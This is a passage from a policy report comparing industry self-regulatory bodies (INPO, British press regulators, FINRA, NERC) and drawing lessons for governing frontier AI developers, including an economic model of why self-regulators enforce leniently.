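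A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model to try to isolate INPO's effect. It found that INPO's work had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The study came before most of the plant sales, so those sales cannot explain its result. But it measured reliability, which is only partly a measure of safety, because a plant can run for years without interruption while a dangerous fault develops.

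### Secrecy, dependence and control by incumbents

INPO gave Peach Bottom its worst rating more than a year before the shutdown, in a report that people living near the plant had no right to see. Confidentiality may make plant staff more honest with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how often INPO gives a good rating to a plant with a serious fault.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had prevented the damage. In 2003 INPO started a program of special visits in response to several cases of leakage and corrosion in reactors of this type.

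The NRC may now be relying on INPO too much. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But the Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO gets much of its influence from the NRC, so fewer NRC inspections could make INPO less effective.

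Devanney, a blogger critical of INPO, objects that the big utilities control it and do not want to welcome new competitors. He also calls it a bloated monopoly that pursues safety with no regard to cost, and says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. The complaint about cost is less persuasive for existing plants, since the companies that pay the dues also control the board. It matters more for newcomers, who would have to follow standards that established operators wrote for large conventional reactors. INPO has set up an advisory committee to hear newcomers' concerns.

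### What AI developers could copy

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) take four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary safety programs can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they draw on developers' expertise and resources. They make five recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

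INPO supports this conclusion only in part, because membership is legally voluntary but hardly so in practice. Unlike INPO, the Frontier Model Forum has no insurer that requires membership and no regulator that can shut down a member's operations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO, and suggests compulsory insurance as a way to make developers take part.

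AI developers could still adopt INPO's methods. Researchers from several labs could visit another lab, watch its staff run a pre-deployment evaluation and report privately to its chief executive. Such a team might notice that managers ignore warnings or that staff are afraid to delay a release. Peach Bottom suggests that employees and contractors also need a way to report problems directly to a regulator, because they see what happens between visits. It also suggests that the regulator needs the power to stop a developer from training or deploying a model until the problems are fixed.

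The incentives would be much harder to copy. Most of the utilities that founded INPO had regional monopolies, so they rarely competed for customers. A utility in Pennsylvania could tell one in Georgia how to prevent a pump failure without losing any business. Safety measures also tend to pay for themselves at a nuclear plant. Place estimates that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million, so a utility that saved $2 million by postponing maintenance would lose money on average if the delay raised the chance of a scram by more than 20 percentage points. An AI developer, by contrast, may gain customers by skipping an evaluation and releasing its model first, and it may reveal its training methods to rivals if it shares what it has learned about a dangerous flaw.

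Competition is already making INPO's work harder. Dozens of companies, many of them Silicon Valley startups, are developing new kinds of reactor and competing for investors and customers. Camacho found that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one hoped to do so within the year. Those that seek a conventional NRC license will have to meet the federal training rule, and insurers may press them to follow INPO's practices. Place told Gallier that developers currently want to protect their designs, and that INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to them.

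## British press regulation, where publishers refused the licensed body

Britain tried to get newspapers to accept an industry body with gentler incentives than those in the American nuclear industry, where an operator that leaves INPO loses its insurance. Since 2014, a panel created by the state has offered official recognition to any press regulator that meets its criteria. Parliament also passed a law that would have rewarded publishers for joining a recognized regulator and made it expensive to stay out. No large national newspaper joined. Ministers never brought the main part of the law into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

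### What Leveson proposed

In July 2011, the public learned that a private investigator working for the *News of the World* had intercepted the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The paper's owner closed it within days, and Prime Minister David Cameron announced a public inquiry led by a senior judge, Sir Brian Leveson, who reported in November 2012.

Leveson and the leaders of the three main parties agreed that the existing self-regulatory body, the Press Complaints Commission, had failed. The press was being given its seventh chance in 70 years to devise its own system, according to Inforrm (2012), a media law blog.

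Leveson still wanted the industry to regulate itself. Full Fact's *Q&A* quotes his proposal that publishers create and pay for a regulator with an independent board. The regulator would write a code of standards, hear complaints, investigate serious breaches, punish offenders and offer cheap arbitration to people with legal claims against its members. Poynter (2012) reported that the board would have no serving editors, members of the House of Commons or ministers. Membership would be voluntary for publishers.

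Leveson proposed a new outside check on the press regulator. A separate recognition body would periodically review whether the regulator met requirements set by an Act of Parliament (Craven, 2012, *Leveson*). Leveson thought this legislation essential but denied that it amounted to statutory regulation of the press.

The main parties instead put most of the scheme into a Royal Charter, a formal grant made by the monarch on ministers' advice. The press petitioned for a rival charter. The UK Government's *Explanatory Note Final Draft Royal Charter 11 October 2013* (2013) records that the responsible committee would not recommend the press's charter, but that the parties then revised the arbitration and standards code provisions in their own. One change let local papers opt out of arbitration if it was causing them serious financial harm.

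The Charter took effect on October 30, 2013, and the Press Recognition Panel began work a year later. The Panel decides whether a regulator that applies for recognition meets 29 criteria, on matters such as independence from publishers and government, investigative powers, funding and access to low-cost arbitration. It then reviews the regulator at intervals. It does not hear complaints about newspapers or punish them. More than one regulator can be recognized at a time. Changing the Charter requires a two-thirds majority in both Houses of Parliament and in the Scottish Parliament, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025).

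### Who would have paid the court costs

The main incentive to join a recognized regulator was section 40 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*. In English courts, the loser of a civil case usually pays the winner's legal costs. Section 40 would have changed this for claims against news publishers, including claims for libel and invasion of privacy. A publisher that belonged to a recognized regulator would not normally have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost, while one that could have joined but had not would normally have had to pay them even if it won.

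Suppose that each side spends £500,000 on a trial and, for simplicity, that a party entitled to its costs recovers all of them. The next table shows what the publisher would pay in legal costs, excluding any damages.

| | Usual rule | Section 40, member | Section 40, non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publisher wins** | £0 | £0 | £1 million |
| **Publisher loses** | £1 million | £500,000 | £1 million |

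Membership would save the publisher £1 million in a case it won and £500,000 in a case it lost. A publisher that fought ten such cases a year and won half would therefore lose £7.5 million a year (*L* in the earlier notation) by staying out. The actual loss would have been less predictable, because a judge could depart from the rule if the regulator's arbitration scheme could not have resolved the dispute, or if a different order was "just and equitable".

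The purpose was to make arbitration attractive to both sides. An ordinary person who could not afford to sue a newspaper would get a cheap hearing if it was a member, or could sue a non-member with less fear of the legal costs. Members would be partly protected from rich people who threaten expensive lawsuits to suppress a story, because a claimant who insisted on going to court could not normally recover their legal costs.

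A second incentive, section 34 of the same Act, did take effect, in November 2015. It lets courts award exemplary damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, and protects members of a recognized regulator from them in most circumstances. But the Press Recognition Panel says publishers have largely avoided the risk by settling nearly all claims before a court could award such damages.

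### How the publishers stayed out

Most of the large publishers founded the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) in September 2014, eight weeks before the Panel existed. IPSO says in its *News & analysis* that it has not sought recognition and does not intend to. The publishers fund it through a separate company, the Regulatory Funding Company, and IPSO would need that company's support to change its rules to meet the Charter's criteria.

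Another regulator, Impress, did apply, and in October 2016 it became the first and so far only body to win recognition. The publishers' trade association, the News Media Association, asked the High Court to overturn the decision and lost. *NMA Impress judgment* (2017) describes Impress as regulating "a number of small or smaller publishers". These publishers posed little commercial threat to national newspapers, but recognizing Impress removed a legal obstacle to using section 40 against other publishers, because the section could not apply until the Panel had recognized at least one regulator.

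Ministers still had to bring section 40 into force. In November 2016 they asked the public whether to do so, and national newspapers printed coupons for readers to send in supporting repeal. The government announced in March 2018 that it would repeal the section. Parliament passed the repeal in May 2024, in the hurried last days before it dissolved for an election, and the Labour opposition let it through. *Outside the system* (Byline Times, March 2025) reported that Labour, by then in government, had no plans to bring the measure back.

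Before the repeal, Impress had 109 publishers with 193 titles, and IPSO had 93 publishers with over 2,600, according to Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive*. That is an average of fewer than two titles per Impress publisher and about 28 per IPSO publisher. Several thousand other publishers belonged to neither. The numbers have probably changed since, but most major national publishers are still outside the recognized system, either in IPSO or handling complaints themselves.

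### What the regulators have done

IPSO had never imposed a fine or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for examining serious or repeated failings at a publisher, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026). The review was published in May 2026, more than eleven years after IPSO began. It also gives these figures for individual complaints:

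| | Rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld at a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 7,876 | 364 | 52 |
| **2024** | 6,524 | 307 | 43 |
| **2025** | 6,284 | 364 | 53 |

IPSO reports 555 investigations for 2025. The Panel leaves out 191 of these because they belong to a category that earlier years' figures did not include.

The Panel emphasizes that IPSO upheld fewer than 1% of complaints. Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher press regulation, makes the same criticism in *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026) and adds that IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage in 2025 without publishing its reasons. But a low percentage could also mean that many people complain about things the code allows. IPSO upheld about one in seven of the complaints it investigated, and it says that 68% of its investigations in 2025 ended favorably for the complainant, counting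 settlements.

IPSO's lack of fines is hard to defend, because a publisher that expects only an adverse ruling each time has little financial reason to stop breaking the rules. In 2026 IPSO ruled against the *Express* website over a headline claiming that a man who went on to kill three people had been allowed to go free "because he was black". This was the fifth *Express* online headline it had found in breach that year, according to Press Gazette's *Express website rapped over headline claiming killer was freed* (2026). The chemical association similarly threatened expulsion for a decade and never used it.

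Impress has passed three reviews by the Press Recognition Panel, the latest in 2025. The Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) says it examined a sample of Impress's cases as well as its rules, but gives no count of investigations or fines to compare with IPSO's. Even a perfect record would be limited evidence, because Impress has never had to punish a national newspaper that had the resources to fight back or leave.

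### Press freedom or escape from regulation

Publishers argue that recognition would give the state power over newspapers. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 additional material*, which accompanies a law textbook for journalists, describes the fear that a government could empower the recognition body to demand tighter rules and harsher penalties. The two-thirds rule protects the Charter against this, but a simple majority could have made section 40, an ordinary law, harsher.

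Another objection to Section 40 is that, compared with the usual rule, it would have cost non-members most in the cases they won. A newspaper could have published a true story about a powerful man, defeated his libel suit and still had to pay his lawyers. The judge might have made an exception, but an editor could not have counted on that when deciding whether to publish. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19's *UK* analysis of the draft Charter made the related point that incentive schemes should not force bloggers to follow codes written for traditional media.

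The opposing view is that dominant companies used press freedom as an excuse to avoid a regulator they could not control. Kathryn Cearns, who chairs the Press Recognition Panel, attributes IPSO's weakness to "regulatory capture by its publishers" in the Panel's *New report* (2024). The Panel is not neutral, since IPSO's refusal to seek recognition has left it with one small regulator to oversee. But the publishers could have given IPSO the independence and powers that the Charter calls for without applying for recognition, which would have kept the state out entirely. They had also asked for a Royal Charter of their own, so they cannot have objected to every kind of official involvement.

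Both motives were probably present. The publishers had a serious argument against section 40, but it does not explain why their own regulator is so mild. It is also not obvious that a free press requires regulation to be optional. The law professor Paul Wragg defends compulsory independent regulation in a book (mentioned in University of Leeds, *Professor Paul Wragg tackles press malpractice in Press Recognition Panel report*).

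### What would have made them join

A large publisher would have joined only if staying out was worse for it than membership. Having to submit to a regulator that could investigate it and order remedies without its consent was a bigger obstacle than the fee. Press Gazette reported that an industry regulator would have to pay up to £300,000 a year toward the Panel's costs, a small sum when split among dozens of publishers.

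Section 40 might have outweighed that drawback if it had been in force, but without it publishers had no reason to join early. The rule depended on whether a publisher was a member when a claim began, so a newspaper could stay out, campaign for repeal and still join if ministers announced a start date. By refusing together, the publishers also made it harder for ministers to bring the section into force, because the penalty would have fallen on almost the whole national press at once. Because the Act set no start date, the government could spare the publishers by doing nothing, whereas a fixed date would have forced it to win a vote to do so.

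While Parliament was debating the repeal, some members proposed keeping the protection for publishers in a recognized regulator but dropping the costs penalty for those outside. The government defeated the proposal, which would have met the objection about newspapers having to pay after they won. It would also have weakened the incentive to join, reducing the value of membership in the example above from £7.5 million a year to £2.5 million.

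The government is now considering a different reward, though not one designed for this purpose. *UK plans trusted news source prominence* (Mann, 2026) reports a June 2026 government proposal that social media companies might have to give trustworthy news a prominent place. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) argues that publishers should have to belong to a recognized regulator to benefit. It opposes a suggestion that following the Editors' Code, which IPSO applies, could be enough. If the government accepted that test, IPSO's members could get the reward without giving up anything.

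Newspapers are already resisting the plan. Petley's *Why the British Press Are Really Angry* recounts the *Telegraph*'s argument that the plan would let the government manipulate what people read. In October the Panel was still asking for evidence on what might persuade more publishers to take part.

AI developers would have a weaker argument than the publishers for refusing a licensed body, because testing before deployment whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not involve judging journalism. Developers could still raise free-speech objections to rules about what their models may say, so a licensed body would be less open to challenge if it began with dangerous capabilities and security.

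AI developers could copy the publishers' tactics. A dozen developers can coordinate a boycott more easily than 93 publishers, and the largest are already planning a body of their own. If that body opens first and the state later licenses a stricter one, developers could cite their existing membership as proof that they are regulated. A state that relies on rewards would then have to reserve them for members of the licensed body.

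## FINRA and compulsory membership under a federal supervisor

An American stockbroker must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to do business, whereas British newspapers could keep publishing without joining a licensed regulator. FINRA is a private nonprofit body that oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, supervises FINRA. Most proposals for a compulsory AI body copy this arrangement.

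### How membership became compulsory

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC but left the stock exchanges to govern their own members. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it, as the Cato Institute recounts in an essay on AI regulation. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges by letting them form associations registered with the SEC. The brokers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

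Joining was voluntary at first, but the Act allowed NASD to forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm that stayed out therefore had to trade with members on the same terms as the public. This made *L*, the loss from leaving, large for most firms, and unlike Britain's section 40, the power did not need a minister to bring it into force. Some firms stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC regulated them directly. In 1983 Congress required almost every broker that deals with the public to join.

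By then the SEC was doing much more than Douglas had intended. Self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short, and in 1975 Congress made more of the private bodies' rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change their rules and write its own. The Cato Institute thinks some of this was justified, since a body that can exclude a firm from its industry is exercising public power. But each new approval or appeal slows self-regulation down, and speed was one reason for having it.

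FINRA formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms. In *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, credits this model with protecting investors without stifling competition and wants Congress to adopt it for AI.

### Who runs FINRA and who pays for it

According to FINRA, its board has 22 seats: ten for the industry, eleven for members of the public with no material business ties to a broker or an SRO, and one for the chief executive. In 2024, FINRA listed twelve public seats. Thomas says the SEC requires a majority of directors to be independent of the industry. Public members now hold only half the seats, so outsiders have a majority only if the chief executive counts as one of them.

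Member firms elect seven of FINRA's ten industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board's chair is also an executive of a regulated firm. Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, has held the position since February 2025, and the large firms reelected him to the board in July 2026, according to FINRA.

FINRA receives no money from taxpayers. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects revenue of $1,623 million and operating expenses of $1,224 million. About $1,089 million of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on a firm's income, its trading volume and the number of its registered staff. Another $420 million comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams, and $114 million from work for other regulators. Small firms pay little. Investment Executive's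 *Brokers to get US$100-million rebate* describes a rebate formula that starts from an annual minimum fee of $1,200.

Revenue from fees linked to members' business is hard to predict. In November 2024 FINRA expected a deficit and asked the SEC for fee increases that would bring in about $450 million a year by 2029, according to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*. Trading then boomed, and FINRA gave back $50 million in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026.

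Independent funding lets FINRA set its own salaries. In 2024 it spent $1,098 million on pay and benefits and ended the year with about 4,200 employees, which works out to roughly $260,000 per employee. That is attractive by government standards, but leading AI researchers earn several times as much. An AI body with the same freedom would still have trouble recruiting them unless the labs lent it staff, as Thomas proposes.

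### How a rule changes

A minor or uncontroversial rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. On April 28, 2026, for example, FINRA filed two new fees to pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of trading in American stocks and options. They took effect the same day, and billing was due to begin in June, according to FINRA (2026).

Other changes need the SEC's approval in advance. Usually, FINRA's board votes on a proposal, then FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days to decide, which it can extend to 90. If it still has doubts, it can open formal proceedings, which may take the total to 240 days. If it misses the final deadline, the rule takes effect without its approval.

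Rule 2210 restricts what brokers may tell the public, including predictions of how an investment will perform. In June 2025, FINRA's board approved a proposal to relax the restriction on predictions, according to GRIP's *FINRA updates rules and rethinks oversight with broader input* (2025). FINRA responded to public comments and amended the proposal on June 30, 2026, more than a year after the vote (FINRA, 2026). Another proposal, on brokers' activities outside their firms, had reached formal proceedings in May, and the SEC set deadlines of May 27 for public comments and June 10 for rebuttals.

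FINRA replaced a rule that required customers who frequently bought and sold the same stock within a day to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. The change affects many small investors. The new standards took effect on June 4, 2026, and FINRA gave firms that needed more time 18 months to adapt.

Thomas says major revisions often take a few months, which looks optimistic for contested rules. He wants an AI body to update its tests by the quick route, but a developer whose model fails a new test will not regard the change as minor. Unless the statute explicitly allows the quick route for such updates, the developer can argue that its rivals on the board have made a major change without the necessary approval.

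### From examination to expulsion

In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations, choosing firms by risk. At that rate the average firm would have one about every three years. FINRA also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations that had a specific cause, and assessed about 15,000 investor complaints.

FINRA barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235, while it suspended four firms and expelled one. It also imposed $77.6 million in fines and ordered firms and brokers to repay $17.1 million to customers. FINRA bars people far more often than it expels firms. A bar threatens a broker's whole career, and the firm cannot take it on for the broker, though it might pay the broker's fine.

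A firm or broker that contests an accusation gets a hearing before a panel, which may include people from other member firms. The loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court of appeals.

These appeals can take years. In August 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, of misusing customers' money, in part by charging them $5,000 a month to keep an account. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered the firm to repay $2.3 million, stop the practices immediately and leave the industry. Alpine appealed to the Council, which put the expulsion on hold. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of disobeying the order to stop and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. Alpine had meanwhile sued, partly on constitutional grounds. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not use the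 faster procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits, as the Cato Institute explains. Alpine was still a member at that point, more than five years after the original complaint.

A delay like that would make expulsion useless against a developer about to release a dangerous model. An AI body would need the power to suspend a release temporarily, and the supervisor would need to review the suspension within days or weeks. A developer whose release was wrongly suspended would lose some sales, but it would not lose its business before anyone had heard its appeal.

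### Why members choose lenient enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a mathematical model of customers, brokers, an SRO that polices fraud, and the government. A customer gives a broker money to invest. Only the broker sees how the investment turned out, so he can report a bad result when it was good and keep the difference. The customer can discourage this by promising him a generous fee for reporting a good result. The more often the SRO investigates reports of bad results, the smaller this fee needs to be.

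The SRO maximizes the total welfare of its members, the brokers. They like high fees, so they prefer fewer investigations than their customers do. But if fees are too high, customers with good alternatives will take their money elsewhere. The SRO therefore chooses the rate of investigation that gives its members the best combination of fees and customers.

*Self-regulation and meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) restates several further assumptions of the model. Brokers dislike risk. They have no wealth of their own, so the worst penalty is to lose everything they would have made on the deal. Customers bear the cost of investigations. An investigation always uncovers the truth, and it costs the government more than it costs the SRO. The government cares only about customers. It sees how often the SRO investigates and then decides whether to investigate as well.

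Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, chose numbers for this model to test it in an experiment. If their units are read as dollars, an investment returns $200 with a probability of 25% and $20 otherwise. An investigation costs the SRO $10 and the government $40. The values of customers' alternatives are spread evenly between $5 and $105. Brokers value money in proportion to its square root, so a second $100 means less to them than the first.

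Let *p* be the share of bad reports investigated, which is also a cheat's chance of being caught. A cheat keeps $180 if nobody investigates and nothing otherwise. The smallest fee *f* that keeps a broker honest therefore satisfies √*f* = (1 − *p*) × √180, or

*f* = 180 × (1 − *p*)².

After paying for the fee and the investigations, the customer receives on average

0.25 × (200 − *f*) + 0.75 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 × *p*.

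If the SRO investigates 32% of bad reports, the fee is about $83 and the customer receives about $42. The 37% of customers whose alternatives are worth less than that will invest. The table compares this rate with two others. The welfare figures are on the experiment's own scale and can be compared only within a column.

| Bad reports investigated | Fee | Customer receives | Customers who invest | Brokers' welfare | Customers' welfare |
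|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | $180 | $20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| **32%** | $83 | $42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| **67%** | $20 | $55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Left to itself, the SRO chooses 32%, although customers would be much better off at 67%.

Now suppose the government can also investigate, and each regulator can choose 0%, 32% or 67%. If the SRO does nothing, the government will investigate 67% of bad reports. Its investigations are expensive, which drives customers away, and the brokers' welfare falls to 8. If the SRO investigates 32%, the government adds another 32% and the brokers end up with 10. If the SRO investigates 67%, the government has no reason to add anything and the brokers get 11, the most they can now get, so the SRO chooses 67%. The possibility of government investigation makes the SRO twice as strict, even though the government investigates nobody. Van Koten and Ortmann report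 that their experiment, in which people played the two regulators, supported the model's predictions.

The threat works only if the government is reasonably good at investigating. If each government investigation costs $55 instead of $40, the government would investigate at a rate of 54%, and the SRO only has to match that. At about $82, the threat has no effect because the government would investigate no more often than the SRO does without the threat. An agency that supervises an AI body would likewise need staff and computers to test models itself. Otherwise, developers would know that the agency could not replace their body's tests with its own.

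The government also has to know what the SRO is doing. Van Koten considers an SRO that can announce a strict policy and then carry out a laxer one before the government finds out. Expecting this, the government ignores the announcement and investigates 67% of bad reports itself, and the SRO does nothing. In the example, the brokers' welfare is then 8 and the customers' is 6, so both are worse off than if the SRO had done the investigating. Van Koten proposes that the government check that the SRO carries out its announced policy, without necessarily taking over the investigations.

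Even a strict SRO can harm customers if they rely on it too much. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found that an SRO's investigations can replace the reputational damage a suspect broker would otherwise suffer, leaving customers worse off.

The model is probably too optimistic for AI, because in it the risk of losing customers gives the SRO a reason to investigate. Most victims of a pandemic or cyberattack that an AI system helped to cause would not be the developer's customers, so they could not protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere. A body that served only its members would therefore have less reason to investigate.

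### Price fixing and Ponzi schemes

The model's prediction of leniency fits the Nasdaq scandal well. NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths (such as $20⅛ or $20⅜). Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 for a gap of an eighth of a dollar.

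The Justice Department sued 24 dealers and settled with them in 1996. The same year, the SEC censured NASD for failing to police its market and found that the dealers had too much influence over NASD. Thomas notes that after the scandal the SEC required NASD to have a more diverse board, with seats for the public. NASD put its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, and between 2000 and 2006 it sold its stake in Nasdaq. Much of FINRA's financial reserve, which stood at $2.3 billion at the end of 2025, comes from that sale.

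The scandal fits the rest of the model less well, because the SEC had the power to step in throughout and NASD still wasn't strict. Van Koten's version may explain this, since the SEC did not know how little NASD was doing until outsiders worked it out from price data. As in the chemical industry, independent researchers needed information about the companies' conduct that the companies could not withhold.

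FINRA failed in a different way with Bernard Madoff, who ran a brokerage firm and, alongside it, a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with new investors' money until it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA's defenders said the scheme was an investment advisory business and therefore outside its jurisdiction, but the Mercatus Center points out that the firm was registered only as a broker for most of the scheme's life, which put it within FINRA's scope. FINRA's internal report also found that it had mishandled five credible tips, one of them from the SEC, about another Ponzi scheme, run by Allen Stanford.

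Other brokers had nothing to gain from Madoff's fraud, so the members' interest in high fees does not explain why FINRA and NASD missed it. In the model, an investigation always finds the truth, but FINRA's and NASD's investigations did not. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving several detailed warnings about Madoff over the years, so a government agency would not necessarily have done better in FINRA's place. FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after the scandal.

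Most broker misconduct is much less spectacular. Egan, Matvos and Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), studied the records of every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which the study defined to include settled customer complaints. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did joined another firm in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

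These figures suggest that *p* × *S* is too small to deter some advisers, especially since some firms hire people whom others have dismissed. As with INPO, there are no non-members to compare with, so we can't tell how much misconduct there would be without FINRA. FINRA also deserves some credit for the evidence, since the study used disciplinary records that it publishes for investors.

FINRA has recently disciplined fewer firms. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports a law firm's count of 431 actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024. FINRA's staff also fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during the year, after a voluntary buyout. InvestmentNews connects the decline in enforcement with the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. That would fit the model that an SRO becomes more lenient when it has less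 to fear from the government. But actions had already been falling for a decade, so the administration cannot be the only cause. FINRA now settles more problems informally, and says that one program led firms to fix the causes of 602 alerts in 2025. If the firms did fix them, fewer punishments may not hurt investors.

### Who holds FINRA to account

Because FINRA is private, the federal freedom of information law does not apply to it and the president does not choose its head. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in a Mercatus working paper that this leaves an important part of the securities markets under a regulator with limited accountability. The Mercatus Center adds that the SEC loses touch with the industry when another body writes the rules and examines the firms. It also cites a government audit that found the SEC's oversight of FINRA inadequate. If that criticism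 is right, it matters a great deal, because in van Koten's version of the model the outcome depends on whether the supervisor knows what the SRO is doing.

Appeals may be a weaker safeguard than they seem. The law review article *Double Deference in Administrative Law* discusses courts that defer to an agency that has itself deferred to a self-regulatory organization. In such cases, a broker can go through several levels of appeal without any outsider reviewing the case completely afresh. Brokers under investigation also lack some of the protections they would have against the government. For example, someone who refuses to answer FINRA's questions risks being barred from the industry, even if the answers might be used in a criminal trial.

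Some critics object that keeping the fines it imposes might tempt FINRA to impose more. FINRA answers that it leaves fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets pay. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of the money, and FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists the permitted purposes, such as educating investors and training staff. These rules seem adequate for an organization whose fines are less than 5% of its revenue. An AI body with a dozen members might depend on a single large fine for much of a year's income, and sending that money to the Treasury would be simpler.

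On accountability more generally, FINRA replies that the SEC examines its work, budget and governance, that it must file every new fee publicly with the SEC, and that Congress can call it to account. The chairmen of the SEC and the futures markets regulator both praised self-regulation at FINRA's conference in May 2026. Thomas notes that the SEC has consistently preferred SROs to the other designs it has compared them with. But the SEC is judging an arrangement that it helped to build and that spares it the cost of examining 3,200 firms.

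Gruver defends this model more broadly, arguing that American capital markets have flourished under it while Europe's have struggled under centralized regulation. The two economies differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

### Three thousand firms or a dozen

An AI body would have only about a dozen members, which would make several of FINRA's problems easier to handle. FINRA has little more than one employee per member firm. An AI body with 300 staff and twelve members would have 25 per member, enough to keep a permanent team at every developer. Thomas argues that no developer could hide in such a small group the way Madoff hid among thousands of brokers. The supervisor would also have only one set of rules to keep track of, whereas the SEC reviews filings from many exchanges as well as FINRA.

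Having so few members would also make each one more powerful. Most brokers have nobody on FINRA's board, and small firms elect their own governors, who can object when large firms write rules that favor themselves. In Thomas's design, every AI developer would have a seat on the board. If twelve members shared the costs equally, each would supply about 8% of the budget, while the average FINRA member supplies about 0.03%. A developer could not withhold its share by resigning, but it could ask Congress to weaken the body, and its request would carry more weight than a small broker's.

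The AI body would also find it harder to compare its members. FINRA sent its members 240,000 report cards on 35 topics in 2025, and because it oversees thousands of firms, it can usually tell when one is behaving oddly. If all twelve developers neglected the same danger, the AI body might mistake this for normal practice. Nasdaq had more than twelve dealers, and they still kept to a pricing convention at their customers' expense.

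Expulsion, the heaviest penalty, would be a much weaker threat from an AI body than it is from FINRA. When FINRA expels a broker, the broker's customers can move to one of thousands of others. Permanently banning a leading AI developer would disrupt the companies and government departments that depend on its models, so the developer might reasonably doubt that the body would do it. Suspending a single model would be a more believable threat. The body could also register individuals, as FINRA does, and bar an executive who concealed a failed safety test, leaving the company to carry on under someone else.

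## The electric grid's reliability body before and after compulsion

American electric utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968 and followed its standards voluntarily for almost forty years. Since 2007, companies that run power plants and high-voltage lines have had to obey the standards or risk a fine. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates interstate electricity sales and transmission, supervises NERC.

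Congress made NERC's standards enforceable but left the industry to write them, and companies can still vote against proposed standards.

### The voluntary council

When a transmission line fails, the power it was carrying moves to other lines. If that overloads them, they shut down too, and a local failure can spread across several states within minutes. A utility that neglects its equipment can therefore cut off its neighbors' customers as well as its own.

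A blackout spread this way across the northeastern United States and Ontario in November 1965. Utilities responded by founding the National Electric Reliability Council, as NERC was then called, on June 1, 1968. According to NERC, the council brought together nine regional organizations and maintained their planning guides. After a 1977 blackout in New York City, Congress let the federal government propose only voluntary standards, and the government never proposed any.

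In 1998 a Department of Energy task force recommended a self-regulatory organization with mandatory standards. At the time, separate companies were taking over generation and transmission that a single utility had once run. Congress was still considering such an organization in August 2003.

### The blackout of August 2003

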